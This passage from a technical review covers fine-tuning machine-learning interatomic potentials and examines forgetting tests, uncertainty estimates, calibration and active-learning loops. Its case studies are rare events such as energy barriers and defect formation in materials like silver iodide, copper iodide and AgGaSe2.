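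| Source of the configurations | DFT labels | Barrier recovered? |
|---|---|---|
| DFT simulation | 200 or 600 | No |
| DFT simulation | 2,000 | Yes |
| Simulation with the older MACE-MP-0 | 600 or 2,000 | No |
| Simulation with the newer MACE-OMAT-0 | 200 | No |
| Simulation with the newer MACE-OMAT-0 | 2,000 | Yes |
| Three rounds, starting from a DFT simulation | 600 in total | Yes |

The data collected with MACE-MP-0 failed even with 2,000 labels, although softening should have helped the model collect high-energy configurations. Such configurations are evidently not enough if they do not resemble those along the true path.

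Repeated rounds of fine-tuning can make a model worse. When the first 200 configurations came from PET-OAM-XL, a strong recent potential, the first model did well and the next round improved it, but later rounds degraded it. Each round trained only on its own 200 configurations, and the researchers attribute the decline to the mix of configurations in the later sets. In a separate test with low-rank updates, keeping the data from earlier rounds helped in the second round but made little difference by the third.

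Starting from a pretrained model also mattered less than the choice of data once there were enough labels. Across the seven materials in the study, training from scratch on 2,000 configurations worked at least as well as ordinary fine-tuning.

### Tests that reveal the damage

The simplest test for forgetting is to compare the model's errors before and after fine-tuning, using a sample of the original data and a few related materials. The comparison should include forces, since a shift in reference energies can exaggerate the damage. If the model will only simulate one material, forgetting about others may not matter, but a simulation can still reach configurations that the new data do not cover.

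Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, offer a way to look for such problems without any DFT calculations. Their 14 checks use properties that every true energy surface has. For example, rotating a cluster must not change its energy, and the extra energy from three atoms interacting together must fade as one of them moves away. If a model deviates from the exact answer by d, its score on that check is

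S = exp(−d/λ)

where λ sets how strict the check is. The overall score is the geometric mean, so a serious failure on one check pulls it down sharply.

Researchers fine-tuned MACE-MP-0 on 572 configurations spread along the sulfur jump. All three fine-tuned models reproduced the barrier. The researchers then ran each model on a related crystal made of eight-atom sulfur rings.

| Fine-tuning method | Force error on held-out data (meV/Å) | Overall score | Simulation of the sulfur crystal |
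|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters, no replay | 55 | 0.04 | Failed at step 140 |
| Low-rank updates | 60 | 0.88 | Completed 10,000 steps |
| Replay with two heads | 151 | 0.99 | Completed 10,000 steps |

In a simulation set to 300 K, the model with the lowest force error heated the crystal to nearly 2,000 K within 100 steps. It had failed the three-atom check almost completely. The checks take minutes, so a user can repeat them throughout fine-tuning. However, an inaccurate model can also score well. The simple Lennard-Jones formula scores 0.99 but describes most real materials badly.

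The most relevant test of a model on a rare event is to compute the event itself. *Data-Efficient Construction of Material-Specific Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials from Ab Initio Molecular Dynamics* (2026) reports that the calculation of the sulfur jump did not converge for SevenNet models fine-tuned on 10 or 200 configurations. An ORB model fine-tuned on 10 configurations predicted an energy of −121 electronvolts at one point on the path, which is absurd for a barrier of about 0.8 electronvolts.

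An accurate prediction of one property can hide an error in another. Kim and colleagues' model, fine-tuned in the ordinary way, predicted reasonable lithium diffusion in electrolytes related to Li₆PS₅Cl, but it kept the crystal frameworks rigid at temperatures where DFT simulations showed some of them collapsing. The model had learned from a compound whose framework stays intact. Checking how the non-lithium atoms moved would have revealed the error.

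Errors inherited from the data may appear only in a long simulation. Recalculating snapshots with DFT reveals a drift in energy errors, but Wong and Yang's false reactions left no visible trace in the energy, because normal thermal fluctuations were just as large. They therefore also measured how unfamiliar each atom's surroundings were. They described the surroundings by a list of numbers x, compressed it using the main patterns of variation in the training data, and reconstructed it as x̂. The squared difference,

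Q = ‖x − x̂‖²

is large when those patterns fit the surroundings badly. For the hydrogen atoms that broke away, Q rose more than two standard deviations above its usual level. It fell again once a hydrogen had attached itself to a different oxygen atom. That position was also wrong, but it looked like the bonds in the training data.

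## How a model's uncertainty is estimated and when it misleads

Wong and Yang's measure Q pointed to the false reactions without any new DFT calculations. An uncertainty estimate has to work without them because it helps decide which calculations are worth running. But without the correct answer, it can only measure something that usually accompanies a large error, such as disagreement between models or distance from the training data, so it misleads when a large error occurs without that sign.

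### How the main estimates work

The most common method is a committee. Several models, typically three to eight, learn the same task, and their average serves as the prediction. If S models predict the values yₛ, the average ȳ and the variance σ² are

ȳ = (1/S) Σₛ yₛ and σ² = (1/(S − 1)) Σₛ (yₛ − ȳ)²

The standard deviation σ is the uncertainty estimate. The models have to differ, or they would always agree. In *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) compare four ways to make them differ. Training each model on its own random resample of the data, or from its own random starting parameters, takes S times as much computation as training one model. Saving one model at several stages of its training, or switching off random parts of it during prediction, requires only one training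 run. All four methods require S predictions for every configuration, so a committee of five makes a simulation about five times slower.

Bayesian methods replace the single best set of parameters θ with a probability distribution over all possible sets. The distribution starts as a prior p(θ), chosen before training, and the training data D update it to a posterior:

p(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) Πᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)

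Each factor in the product is the probability of a training label yᵢ if θ were correct. For a neural network, the posterior is too complicated to compute exactly, so researchers draw sample sets of parameters from it and measure how much the predictions vary between them. These sets form another kind of committee, which takes a similar amount of computation to run. Rensmeyer, Kramer and Niggemann (2025), in *On-the-Fly Fine-Tuning of Foundational Neural Network Potentials*, centre the prior on a pretrained model's parameters, which lets them fine-tune the model during a simulation.

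For a Gaussian process, the posterior variance has an exact formula:

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹k

Here k(x, x) is the similarity of the new configuration to itself, the vector k holds its similarity to each training example, K holds the similarities among the training examples, and σₙ² allows for noise in the labels. With a single noiseless example and k(x, x) = 1, the formula reduces to 1 − k², so a similarity of 0.9 gives a variance of 0.19 and a similarity of 0.1 gives 0.99. The standard calculation is slow for large training sets because computing time grows with the cube of the number of examples. The similarities can also come from a pretrained neural network, which in some tests has worked better than committees for selecting data.

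The extrapolation grade applies to simpler potentials whose energy is a weighted sum of m fixed features. The method picks m atomic environments from the training data and writes their features as the rows of a square matrix A. It chooses them so that the rows span the largest possible volume, |det A|. For a new environment with features b, the grade γ is

c = bA⁻¹ and γ = maxⱼ |cⱼ|

Replacing row j with b multiplies the volume by |cⱼ|, so γ is the largest factor by which the new environment could multiply it. Suppose there are two features and the chosen environments are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A new environment at (0.6, 0.5) has γ = 0.6 and lies within the covered range, while one at (3, 0.2) has γ = 3 and requires extrapolation. According to Chepkasov and colleagues, users commonly treat a γ above 1 as extrapolation and a γ above about 10 as too extreme to trust even temporarily. Computing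 γ takes only one matrix multiplication per environment.

Neural networks allow a similar check. If h(x) is the list of features that the model computes internally, the distance to the nearest training example is

d(x) = minᵢ ‖h(x) − h(xᵢ)‖

Estimating uncertainty from a structure's distance to the training data requires only one model, but it also requires that model's training data or a summary of them. Chepkasov and colleagues describe work by Li and Walsh, who mapped seven universal potentials onto a common set of features and used distances in that feature space to detect unfamiliar structures. Li and Walsh had not established how those distances relate to the size of the error.

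Distance, the extrapolation grade and, once its settings are fixed, the variance of a Gaussian process depend on the inputs but not on the labels. They indicate whether a configuration is unfamiliar, but not whether the prediction is wrong. For example, Kreiman and Krishnapriyan found large errors on MACE-MP's own training data, where every configuration is at distance zero from the training set.

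### How to check calibration

Calibration is the agreement between a model's estimated uncertainty and its actual errors. Checking it requires labelled examples that were not used in training. About 90% of the correct values should fall inside the model's 90% intervals. If errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, about 68% of the correct values should fall within one σ of the prediction.

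When the stated uncertainties are too small or too large by a steady factor, rescaling can correct them:

σ_new = ξσ, with ξ² = Σᵢ eᵢ² / Σᵢ σᵢ²

where eᵢ is the error on test example i. In an example from Rensmeyer and colleagues, a stated standard deviation of 1 corresponds to an actual one of 1.5, so ξ is 1.5.

An estimate can also rank predictions well without being calibrated. Multiplying every σ by ten, for example, ruins the calibration but leaves the ranking unchanged. Researchers usually measure ranking with a rank correlation, which is 1 when the order of the uncertainties matches the order of the errors and 0 when there is no relation. Even an ideal estimate would not reach 1, because a prediction with a wide range of possible errors may happen to be right. Good ranking is enough for choosing the next hundred configurations to label, but deciding whether a simulation is accurate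 enough to stop adding data also requires calibration.

A calibration test, like an average error, can fail to reveal poor performance on rare events. Suppose one case in a thousand is rare and the model's 90% interval never contains the correct value for these cases. If the intervals contain the correct value in 90% of the other cases, they still contain it in 89.9% of all cases. A scaling factor ξ fitted to the same test set would also reflect mainly the ordinary cases.

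Rensmeyer and colleagues explain that active learning adds a further difficulty, because the only errors available for calibration come from configurations that the loop sent to DFT for their high uncertainty. If the scaling factor is too small, few configurations reach the threshold, so there is little data to reveal that the factor is wrong. Chepkasov and colleagues consider calibration on the unlabelled candidates from which the loop selects a largely unsolved problem.

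### Errors that every model shares

Suppose that four models predict forces of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 electronvolts per ångström on an atom, and DFT gives 1.5. The average prediction is 1.0 and the standard deviation is

σ = √[(0.01 + 0 + 0 + 0.01) / 3] ≈ 0.08

The error of the average is 0.5, six times the stated uncertainty. An exact identity shows what the committee misses. If t is the true value, the average squared error of the individual models splits into two parts:

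(1/S) Σₛ (yₛ − t)² = (ȳ − t)² + (1/S) Σₛ (yₛ − ȳ)²

In this example, the squared error of 0.255 consists of 0.250 from an error that all four models share and 0.005 from their disagreement, which is only 2% of the total. Adding more models of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the disagreement but would not reveal the shared error.

Softening is an error of this kind, shared by M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0 despite their different designs. Their average errors on the magnesium paths are 0.49, 0.39 and 0.30 electronvolts. On a path where each model's prediction was too low by its average error, the three predictions would have a standard deviation of 0.095 electronvolts, while their mean would be 0.39 electronvolts too low. A user who relied on the disagreement between models would expect an error about a quarter as large as the real one. Similarly, the weather models trained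 without strong cyclones agreed on forecasts that were far too weak.

Models can also share an error because their design cannot fit the data. Fitting a straight line to points on a curve is the simplest case. With a million points, the best line is almost perfectly determined, but it still misses most of them. Perez, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials*, explain why Bayesian methods do not reveal this problem, which statisticians call misspecification. For N training points, the posterior is proportional to

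p(θ) exp[−N s²(θ) / ε²]

where s²(θ) is the average squared error with parameters θ and ε is the assumed noise in the labels. As N grows, the posterior concentrates on the parameters with the lowest average error, even if that error is far from zero. The noise in well-converged DFT labels is also very small, which makes the posterior narrower still.

For each training point, their alternative finds the parameters that reproduce that point exactly while keeping the overall error as low as possible. If no single set of parameters fits every point, these solutions differ, and their range is taken as the uncertainty. Perez and colleagues applied the method to a potential for tungsten and drew 500 models from the range. On test configurations, the correct value fell outside the span of the 500 predictions for only 2.1% of energies and 3.3% of forces.

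They also tested the method on a rare event, the hop of an atom into a neighbouring vacancy. The best-fit potential put the barrier about 0.5 electronvolts too high, and the 500 models gave a realistic estimate of this error, although the training data had not been designed to include such hops. This test covered only one barrier, however, and the training set was built to cover an unusually wide range of configurations. The method might not work as well with relaxation data, because it estimates uncertainty only from errors on the training set.

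The estimated uncertainty ranges can also be too wide. For tungsten surfaces, the standard deviation was about four times the actual error. *Physics Informed Priors for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) also reports an overly wide range for a MACE model. This is a problem when the quantity of interest is a hopping rate. With an uncertainty of 0.5 electronvolts in the barrier, the user knows to run a DFT calculation but has little idea of how fast the atom moves.

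### Where disagreement tracks error

Disagreement within a committee of universal potentials has tracked error well for defects in metals. In *Universal machine learning interatomic potentials poised to supplant DFT*, Shuang, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared six versions of EquiformerV2, which differed in size and training data, on tests that included grain boundaries, dislocations and vacancies in pure metals and alloys. Chepkasov and colleagues give the rank correlations between disagreement and error as 0.88 for energy and 0.70 for forces, so the committee could identify many of the configurations that most needed a DFT label.

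The committee's uncertainty estimates were less well calibrated. Its disagreement on energies was about as large as the energy error, but its disagreement on forces was usually smaller than the force error. Shuang and colleagues also left out two datasets, with more than 17,000 configurations in total, because universal potentials were known to do badly on them: small tungsten clusters with exposed surfaces, and magnesium structures with very high energies. The result supports using a committee for fairly familiar kinds of defects, but the analysis did not test the most extreme cases or include barriers.

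A more varied committee has passed a harder test. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models*, combined eleven existing universal potentials with different designs, which avoided the cost of training new ones. For each configuration, they computed

U = √{Σₖ wₖ [maxⱼ ‖Fⱼₖ − F̄ⱼ‖]²}

where Fⱼₖ is the force that model k predicts on atom j, F̄ⱼ is the average over the models, and the weight wₖ is larger for more accurate models. Taking the maximum over the atoms prevents a single badly described atom from disappearing in an average over a large crystal.

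On more than a million test configurations from OMat24, the uncertainty estimate U had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the force error. On about 378,000 configurations from other datasets, the correlation was between 0.82 and 0.92, depending on the type of material. For one alloy of tungsten, tantalum, chromium and vanadium, discarding the least certain 5% of configurations reduced the force error from 10 to below 0.1 electronvolts per ångström, because a few extreme structures had caused almost all of the error.

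Liu and colleagues added 113 extreme tungsten structures with atoms squeezed very close together, as happens when radiation strikes a metal. Most of these had both high uncertainties and high errors. Such failures are relatively easy to detect because the forces are enormous, and models that extrapolate towards them are likely to predict very different values. But an atom crossing a barrier may experience ordinary forces, which several models can underestimate by similar amounts. Liu and colleagues did not test U on barriers.

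Their comparison also shows why a high rank correlation is not enough. The Orb potential's built-in confidence score had the same rank correlation with the force error as U, 0.87. Yet at a given confidence, the error could vary by a factor of up to 100, and some configurations with moderate confidence had errors above 10 electronvolts per ångström. When errors range from thousandths of a unit to hundreds, an estimate can rank most of them correctly and still miss some of the worst.

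### Where models agree and are wrong

Kurniawan and colleagues tested committees more directly on extrapolation. They used each of the four methods to make a committee of 100 small neural networks, trained on 4,788 configurations of diamond, graphite and graphene. On held-out configurations similar to the training data, most committees gave uncertainties about as large as their errors. Resampling the data gave uncertainties that correlated most strongly with the error but were often too small, probably because consecutive frames of a simulation are so alike that the resampled datasets hardly differ.

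The researchers then stretched and compressed the crystals by up to 10% and compared the predicted energies with DFT. As the errors grew, the uncertainty often levelled off or fell. The worst case was diamond, whose energy should rise steadily as the crystal stretches. The predicted energy flattened out instead, and most of the DFT values fell outside a band of one standard deviation. The training data included diamond but few atomic environments like those in the stretched and compressed crystals.

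A plausible cause is the networks' activation function, the hyperbolic tangent, which levels off for large inputs. Far from the training data, every model's prediction may then flatten, so the differences between them stop growing. Modern universal potentials have other designs and much broader training data, so the carbon result may not apply to them in the same form. But other researchers have reported overconfident committees for newer designs. MatterSim's uncertainty estimates, for example, come from five models of the same design, and Liu and colleagues note that they are systematically too low.

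Fine-tuning makes the problem worse, because every member of the committee starts from the same pretrained parameters. Chtchelkatchev, Magnitskaya and Ryltsev (2026), in *Adaptive fine-tuning of foundation models for crystal structure prediction*, encountered this while searching for compounds of calcium, iron and nickel that are stable at high pressure. They fine-tuned DPA-3, a universal potential, on about 6,800 configurations. The energies predicted by committee members differed by less than 1 millielectronvolt per atom, even when they gave each model new random output layers before fine-tuning. The model's average energy error was 11 millielectronvolts per atom, so the disagreement was less than a tenth of the error and useless for choosing new data.

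They therefore trained a second potential with a different design on the same DFT data. DPA-3 passes information between atoms along a graph, while the second potential describes each atom by the distances and angles to its neighbours. The researchers compared the two on energies, forces and the product of pressure and volume, PV. This product matters because the stable structure at pressure P is the one with the lowest enthalpy,

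H = E + PV

If the two predictions of PV differed by more than 0.04 electronvolts per atom, the configuration was calculated with DFT and added to the training data. The first round found several hundred such configurations, and after three rounds only about ten large disagreements remained. Average accuracy hardly changed, but false low-energy structures disappeared from the search.

Chtchelkatchev and colleagues did not compare their selection of data with a random one, so adding any 500 or so configurations might have produced some of the improvement. Because both potentials were trained on the same labels, they could still share errors wherever those labels were missing. The researchers searched for stable structures in crystals under extreme compression, which are well outside most pretraining data, but did not test the barriers between those structures.

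### Estimating reliability from one model

A committee of large universal potentials is expensive, so researchers have looked for signs of error inside a single model. Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026), in *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, propose a method named PROBE. It does not estimate the size of the error, only whether the error is likely to be above a threshold:

1. Run the pretrained potential on molecules with known energies, and label each prediction reliable if its error is below the median for the training data.
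2. Train a small classifier to predict this label from the features that the potential computes for each atom. The potential itself stays unchanged.
3. For a new molecule, use the classifier's output as the probability that the prediction is reliable.

Unlike a committee, PROBE learns from actual errors. If a potential always underestimates the energy of molecules with a certain kind of bond, the classifier can learn to flag those molecules, even though the models in a committee might all predict the same wrong value. But it needs labelled examples of the failure, which are missing for rare events.

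Mehdi and colleagues tested PROBE with AIMNet2, a molecular potential, on 3.76 million held-out molecules. A prediction counted as reliable if its error was below about 0.07 electronvolts, and 60% of predictions met this threshold. PROBE classified 71.6% of the predictions correctly. A committee of four AIMNet2 models, divided at its median disagreement, classified 57.6% correctly, which is less than the 60% that calling every prediction reliable would have scored. Dividing at the median put the committee at a slight disadvantage, but a perfect ranking would still have scored 90%. The rank correlation between the committee's disagreement and the error was 0.229, far below the values for metal defects.

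PROBE does better if it may leave doubtful cases undecided. When it assigned a probability of at least 90% to either answer, which it did for 24% of the molecules, it was right 93% of the time. The average error was 0.03 electronvolts for the molecules it then called reliable and 0.44 for those it called unreliable. To check calibration, Mehdi and colleagues grouped the predictions by stated probability and compared each group's average probability pᵦ with the share f_b that turned out as stated:

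Σ_b (n_b / n) |p_b − f_b|

where n_b of the n predictions fall in group b. The result was 0.039, so the stated probabilities were off by about 4 percentage points on average. On MACE-OFF23, a different potential tested on 50,195 molecules, PROBE classified 80.5% correctly and the calibration error was 0.011. It adds less than 1% to the computing time of either potential.

These results do not establish that PROBE detects rare events. The held-out molecules covered much the same chemistry as the training data, and half of the training examples counted as unreliable, so the classifier mostly learned to separate ordinary errors from slightly larger ones. Mehdi and colleagues found that the classifier performed much worse when they moved the threshold for counting a prediction as unreliable far from the median. They evaluated energies but not forces, and they left testing on unfamiliar chemistry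 to future work, for example by training without heavy halogens and then testing on them. PROBE often flagged molecules containing iodine, which is encouraging, but AIMNet2 had already been trained on molecules containing it.

Mapping wildfire scars from satellite images is a test closer to a rare event. When a pretrained model maps these scars, Cohrs and colleagues' method, SHRUG-FM, checks for unfamiliar images and doubtful predictions. To find unfamiliar images, it sorts the pretraining images into 15 clusters and measures how far a new image is from the cluster centres, both in the raw data and in the model's internal features. To find doubtful predictions, it trains several small output networks on top of the frozen pretrained model and measures how much their maps disagree.

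Cohrs and colleagues grouped the test scenes by features of the landscape and found that groups less like the pretraining data had less accurate maps. Accuracy was lower in low-lying areas and near large rivers, with a cluster of poor results in the southeastern United States. These findings may help developers decide where to collect more images. But the relationship is between group averages, so it is weaker evidence that a scene's distance from the pretraining data can identify an individual bad map.

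Filtering by disagreement between the output networks removed many bad maps and few good ones. But it failed to catch a set of images in which the model had missed the burn scar entirely. SHRUG-FM averages the disagreement over the area that the model marks as burned, so when the model marks no area, there is almost nothing to average. Cohrs and colleagues suggest including pixels with a lower predicted probability of burning. That could catch scars to which the model assigned some probability, but not those that every output network confidently classified as unburned land.

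## How uncertainty guides the search for new training data

An uncertainty estimate can miss some errors and still be useful for deciding what to label next. But active learning can only score configurations that some search has produced. If no simulation has crossed a particular energy barrier, the configurations at the top of it stay out of the training data, however uncertain the model would be about them.

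### Two ways to run the loop

On-the-fly active learning checks the uncertainty at every step of a simulation and pauses for a DFT calculation when it gets too high. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* traces the idea to a scheme by Csányi and colleagues, which used quantum calculations to refit a potential as the simulation ran. Vandermause, Torrisi and colleagues (2019), in *On-the-Fly Active Learning of Interpretable Bayesian Force Fields for Atomistic Rare Events*, present a later version called FLARE, which works as follows:

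1. Label the starting configuration with DFT and fit a Gaussian process to the forces on some of its atoms.
2. Predict the force on every atom, with an uncertainty for each component.
3. If all the uncertainties are below a threshold, move the atoms and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, pause and run DFT. Add the most uncertain atomic environments to the training data, refit the model and resume the simulation.

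Pool-based active learning generates the candidates first, often by running a simulation with a fast or pretrained potential. It then scores the whole pool, selects a batch for DFT calculations and updates the model before the next round. As Chepkasov and colleagues explain, this lets researchers compare candidates. Consecutive frames of a simulation are nearly identical, so the hundred most uncertain frames may all show the same event. Grouping similar frames and taking a few from each group avoids calculating almost the same label many times. The DFT calculations can also run in parallel, whereas an on-the-fly simulation has to pause for each one.

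On-the-fly learning has the advantage of correcting the model before the simulation has gone far wrong. A pool, by contrast, contains the flaws of the model that generated it, and these probably explain the false reactions in Wong and Yang's liquid.

### Thresholds and stopping rules

The loop wastes calculations on familiar configurations if the threshold is too low and misses errors if it is too high. Chepkasov and colleagues describe a test in which Podryabinkin and Shapeev raised the threshold for the extrapolation grade from 1 to 11. The number of DFT calculations fell from 3,712 to 397, and the typical force error stayed at about 0.015 electronvolts per ångström, but the largest error rose. Podryabinkin and Shapeev recommend a threshold between 2 and 11. The lower part of that range is probably better for studying rare events, where the largest errors matter more than the typical one.

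FLARE sets its threshold as a multiple of the noise uncertainty σₙ, the error that remains even on familiar configurations because the model is too simple to fit them exactly. The user doesn't have to guess a tolerance, but it can change during the simulation. When Vandermause and colleagues melted an aluminium crystal, σₙ rose sharply because the liquid is harder to describe, and the threshold rose with it. The model needed about as many calculations for the liquid as for the solid, but the higher threshold allowed larger errors.

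Committees also need tuning. Kulichenko, Barros and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-driven dynamics for active learning of interatomic potentials*, found that a threshold developed for organic molecules in general was too low for glycine alone. The loop kept collecting similar shapes, which made it harder for the simulations to reach higher energies, so they raised the threshold by about half.

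A loop usually stops when the uncertainty stays below the threshold throughout the simulations of interest, or when the error on a test set is small enough. Kang, Purcell and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating the Training and Improving the Reliability of Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, warn that a model with a low test error can still fail on a rare event later. Low uncertainty may mean that the model is accurate, or only that the simulation has stayed among configurations similar to the training data. They therefore recommend checking the uncertainty during the final simulations as well, and restarting the loop if it rises.

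### Silver iodide with 39 calculations

Above about 420 K, silver iodide has a crystal structure through which silver ions move almost as freely as in a liquid. Vandermause and colleagues trained a potential for it from scratch during a single 15-picosecond simulation of 48 atoms, in which they raised the temperature twice. They set the threshold at 2σₙ and added the ten most uncertain atomic environments after each DFT calculation. The run needed 39 DFT calculations.

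They then used the potential to simulate 10,976 atoms for a nanosecond at each of ten temperatures. Silver diffusion increased sharply between 400 and 450 K, which agrees with the measured transition. The diffusion rates implied a barrier of 0.107 electronvolts, compared with 0.114 in DFT simulations and 0.093 in experiments. At lower temperatures the crystal correctly changed into a structure in which silver hardly moves, although the training simulation had covered only the fast-conducting structure.

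Silver ions hop so often in the hot crystal that even a short simulation contains many hops. A vacancy in aluminium is harder, because it hopped only every few hundred picoseconds in a one-nanosecond training run. The loop made most of its DFT calculations early and none after about 400 picoseconds, and the potential's energies along the hop agreed closely with DFT. But the simulated metal averaged 734 K, and at room temperature the vacancy would have hopped far less often, so the loop might have finished before any hop occurred.

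### Steering a simulation towards uncertain states

Running a simulation until a rare event occurs is often impractical. An ion that must cross an energy barrier of 0.6 electronvolts hops about 830 times a second at 300 K, so a one-nanosecond simulation has less than a one-in-a-million chance of including a hop.

Uncertainty-driven dynamics, the method that Kulichenko and colleagues propose, adds an artificial energy that depends on how much a committee disagrees:

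E_bias = A[exp(−ρ² / 2B²) − 1]

Here ρ is the standard deviation of the committee's energy predictions divided by the square root of the number of atoms. Both ρ and the bias are zero where the models agree, and the bias is close to −A where ρ is much larger than B. The bias therefore lowers the energy of uncertain regions by up to A, making them easier for the simulation to reach. The slope of E_bias adds a force towards those regions. Computing this force adds almost no running time, since the committee already predicts all the energies and forces involved.

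A should be at least as large as the barriers of interest. For glycine, a value about five times the average barrier worked best. B controls how sharply the bias varies. If B is too small, the artificial forces overwhelm the real ones, and if it is too large, the bias is too smooth to affect the motion much. Kulichenko and colleagues chose B by trial and suggest keeping the average ratio of artificial to real forces at about 0.36.

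They tested the steering on acetylacetone, a small molecule in which a proton can jump from one oxygen atom to another. The committee consisted of pretrained ANI-1x potentials, which had not been trained on bond-breaking reactions. According to *The ANI-1ccx and ANI-1x data sets, coupled-cluster and density functional theory properties*, their training data came from an active-learning loop. That loop evidently covered this jump poorly, because ANI-1x predicts a barrier of 0.27 electronvolts, compared with 0.20 in DFT. At 350 K, this error makes the jump about ten times rarer than it should be, so an ordinary simulation would tend to miss the configurations that could correct the model.

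In half a nanosecond of simulation at 350 K, the proton jumped 90 times with the bias and never without it. An unbiased simulation at 620 K produced 48 jumps, but the heat distorted the rest of the molecule. The spread of carbon–hydrogen bond lengths in its methyl groups rose from 0.03 to 0.04 ångströms, while the bias at 350 K left it at 0.03. Kulichenko and colleagues did not retrain the potentials on these jumps, so the test shows that the bias finds the rare event but not whether the resulting data correct the barrier.

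The researchers ran the whole loop, including retraining, on glycine. They switched the bias on only in the fifteenth round, because an early model might have led the simulation into impossible structures. By the end, the biased loop had collected 289 configurations from a sparsely covered high-energy region, compared with 105 for the unbiased loop at the same temperature. It also found the rotation of a hydroxyl group over a barrier of about 0.65 electronvolts, which the unbiased loop missed. But the model from the unbiased loop was slightly more accurate on 50,000 ordinary configurations at 400 K. The biased model did best when the researchers tested each model on data from the other loops.

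An unbiased loop at 600 K collected almost the same number of high-energy configurations, 290, but needed longer simulations to find them. Moderate heating may therefore be a reasonable substitute for the bias when the molecule is sturdy. The bias is more useful for materials that melt or fall apart when hot.

Uncertainty-driven dynamics does not steer the simulation towards errors that the whole committee shares, such as softening, because the committee's disagreement, ρ, stays small there. Even if the simulation crossed a softened barrier, the loop would be unlikely to select the new configurations for labelling.

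### Metadynamics and searches for reaction paths

Metadynamics is an older way of pushing a simulation out of a valley. The user chooses a quantity s that tracks the event, such as the distance between two atoms, and the simulation adds a small hill of energy at each value of s that it visits:

V(s) = Σₖ W exp[−(s − sₖ)² / 2b²]

W is the height of each hill, b is its width, and sₖ is the value of s when the simulation added hill k. The hills fill the valley until the system crosses a pass into the next one. This works even if the model's uncertainty at the pass is low, because the bias depends only on where the simulation has been. However, the user has to know which quantity to follow, and a poor choice may hide the path that matters.

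In an ordinary active-learning loop, each new round would have to fill the valley again. Chepkasov and colleagues describe a variant by Vitartas and colleagues that keeps the hills from one round to the next and averages them across parallel simulations. Chepkasov and colleagues also describe a comparison by Zaverkin and colleagues on MIL-53(Al), a flexible porous crystal. The simulations were steered by uncertainty, with a push on the size and shape of the crystal's repeating cell. This did better than metadynamics with a hand-picked quantity once the loop had collected about 200 configurations.

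For chemical reactions, a program can search directly for paths between reactants and products. Achar and colleagues, whose method Chepkasov and colleagues also review, alternate ordinary active learning with a reaction search. The search proposes possible products, uses the current potential to find a path from the starting molecule to each one, and relabels configurations along the path where the forces differ too much from DFT. Errors in the potential may make the first paths wrong, but DFT labels along them improve the next search. A search limited to plausible products can still miss unexpected reactions.

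A search can also reach a state too large to label. Simulating dislocations, the line defects that let metals bend, takes thousands of atoms, far more than DFT can handle. Hodapp and Shapeev cut out the roughly 100 atoms around each unfamiliar spot and rebuilt them as a small repeating crystal that DFT could calculate. With only 20 to 40 such configurations, they estimated the stress needed to move a dislocation through tungsten at 2.29 gigapascals, within the range of earlier DFT estimates.

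### A missing valley and a false one

Kang and colleagues show how an active-learning loop can find rare events that no one specified in advance. They started with 112 crystals for which long DFT simulations already existed. For each material, they trained a separate set of potentials from scratch rather than using pretrained ones. On held-out frames, all the potentials had energy errors below 1 millielectronvolt per atom and force errors below 0.01 electronvolts per ångström.

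Ten of the 112 potentials still behaved wrongly in longer simulations or away from the training data. Nine of them, including the one for the semiconductor AgGaSe₂, had an energy valley that is absent in DFT, and the one for copper iodide lacked a valley that DFT has.

For each material, the loop used a committee of six models, trained on three different subsets of the data with two random starting points each. It began with 30 configurations from a DFT simulation and added 30 per round from simulations at 300 K with the committee's average forces. Its rule for selecting a configuration multiplied two probabilities:

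P = P_uncertainty × P_energy

P_uncertainty reaches one half when the uncertainty is two standard deviations above its average for ordinary configurations, and approaches 1 beyond that. P_energy is 1 until the predicted energy is one standard deviation above average. For an energy z standard deviations above average, it then falls as

P_energy ≈ exp[−2(z − 1)]

so a configuration three standard deviations above average keeps only about a 2% chance. This prevents the loop from filling up with configurations that are uncertain only because they are absurd. The cut-off is gradual because the predicted energy may itself be wrong, and a strict limit could exclude a real valley that the model places too high.

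In copper iodide at 300 K, a defect occasionally forms without any outside disturbance. In one DFT simulation it appeared only after 35 picoseconds, and in others at different times or not at all. Kang and colleagues deliberately trained the first potential on a simulation without it. To detect the defect, they measured how much of the force came from departures from a simple parabolic valley:

A(t) = √[Σ F_anh² / Σ F²]

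where F is the actual force and F_anh is the part that a parabolic energy surface does not explain. When the defect forms, A jumps from about 0.5 to 1.2.

The first potential never produced the defect in 30 simulations of one nanosecond each. It predicted no energy minimum at the end of the path from the perfect crystal to the defect. After five rounds, which added 150 configurations in total, the potential matched the DFT energies along the path and the defect appeared in its simulations. Presumably the early simulations got partway to the defect, where the models began to disagree, and each round of labels extended the region that the next could explore.

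An earlier DFT study found that such a defect reduces copper iodide's thermal conductivity by a factor of 3.5. Before active learning, the potential greatly overestimated how long the crystal's vibrations last. Afterwards, it agreed closely with DFT. But the usual checks, which calculate vibrations from tiny displacements around the energy minimum, gave good results both before and after active learning, so a researcher relying on them would have approved the faulty potential.

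AgGaSe₂ had the opposite problem. A potential trained on 300 frames from a DFT simulation seemed excellent, but 480 picoseconds into a simulation that used it, a defect formed that has a very high energy according to DFT. Adding more frames from the same DFT simulation did not help, because none were close to the structures to which the potential wrongly assigned a low energy.

The loop could correct this error only after a simulation had crossed into the false valley. Kang and colleagues ran it separately with uncertainty measures based on energies, the largest force disagreement, and A. Simulations entered the valley only in the force-based loop, which then corrected the error, and 30 further one-nanosecond simulations produced no false defects. The other two loops left the error uncorrected. Chance determined which simulations entered the valley, so this result is not evidence that forces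 are a better measure of uncertainty.

The corrected potential had a larger average error on ordinary configurations than the uncorrected ones, though still below 0.5 millielectronvolts per atom. A developer choosing by average error would therefore have picked one of the uncorrected potentials, which produce false defects.

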